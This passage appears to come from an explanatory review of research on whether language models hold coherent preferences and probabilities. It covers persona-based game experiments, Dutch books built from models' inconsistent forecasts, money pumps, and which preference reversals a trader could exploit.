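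Critics of Mazeika and colleagues also object that answering multiple-choice questions is not acting. People often say they value their health and then skip the gym, and a model's survey answers might predict its actions no better. A defender can reply that a language model acts only when asked what to do next, so its answers are closer to its actions than a person's are.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' priorities, as measured by standard tasks, predict their choices in games. They gave models personas with 24 sets of priorities, such as caring more about the environment than about their own payoff. The models completed 15 tasks for measuring these priorities and played three games about sharing costs or resources.

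Abels and colleagues jointly estimated what each player valued and the flaws in how it chose, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating its last move or making random mistakes. If they had estimated values alone, a player that kept repeating its first move could have appeared to value whatever that move brought.

Preferences measured in the standard tasks did not consistently predict play in the games, so the critics are right about answers to those tasks. But a model fitted to a player's choices in one game helped predict its choices in the others, so the players were not choosing arbitrarily. The personas supplied many of the players' priorities, so this result fits the view that a tendency belongs to a character at least as well as the view that it belongs to the language model itself.

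### Incoherent forecasts

Models' probabilities can contradict each other too. In one example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model assigned a 40.00% chance to a share's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the neighboring range, and 81.67% to either of them. The first two add up to only 78.33%. If bets paying $1 were priced at these probabilities, a trader could make about 3.3 cents whatever the share does. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

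Andrews and Sarkar looked for the most profitable Dutch book against each of 15 models, meaning a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for gpt-oss-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Details irrelevant to the share price could increase the profit tenfold, so a trader could in principle raise it that much by choosing the details. However, the bets were hypothetical, and no model agreed to any of them.

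The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz treats Dutch books as arguments about beliefs and money pumps as arguments about preferences. A forecaster whose percentages don't add up still prefers more money to less, and could fix the problem by correcting the percentages. The candidate with circular preferences among university posts could have every fact right and still pay for each swap, so the preferences themselves would have to change.

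A Dutch book also needs a forecaster who will bet at the stated odds, and a cautious one may refuse. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. A Dutch book built from a model's forecasts might therefore fail because the model may not choose the bets those forecasts favor.

The two problems look most alike when only the description changes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a check on whether a model's probability for an event changes with the phrase that names it. If the model gives the same event 40% under one name and 45% under another, a trader can buy a bet on it under the first name and sell the bet back under the second. This is similar to the case of the ticket, which the chooser sells when it is described as a gain and buys back when it is described as a loss.

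### Which failures a trader could use

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in 2025 that money pumps can exploit language models. According to Andrews, they also showed that Dutch books built from the models' probabilities can exploit them. They proposed ways to correct the models' outputs afterwards.

A trader can profit from a reversal if it recurs and if completing both trades leaves the owner poorer. Selling below one's buying price meets both conditions. Favoring the first option does too, when the options are close in value and the trader chooses their order. The few comparisons in which Ford and colleagues' two kinds of question favored different offers also meet the conditions, if the trader can influence which question the assistant answers. Random errors can also lose the owner money when a trader keeps repeating an offer. The owner can reduce that loss by asking the model several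 times and taking the majority answer, but this does not help with reversals that recur.

A trader can't make money from a model just because it favors the option labeled A among identical portfolios, or because its answers about how much better one room is than another vary while it keeps choosing the same room.

Most of the profitable reversals depend on a change in the question. The model favors whichever portfolio comes first, or names one price as a seller and another as a buyer. That is reason enough not to let it manage money unsupervised. But it is weak evidence of irrational preferences, because the model may just be responding to the order or the role, without having a ranking that conflicts with itself.

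A circle of preferences would be much stronger evidence if it remained after averaging, with the wording and role fixed and both orders included. Buchanan and Foster came closest to testing for this and found very few circles, except in Haiku. The certainty effect would also be stronger evidence, since it involves no rewording. GPT-3's successors showed this effect in 2023, but a model that reliably picks the option with the higher expected value would not show it.
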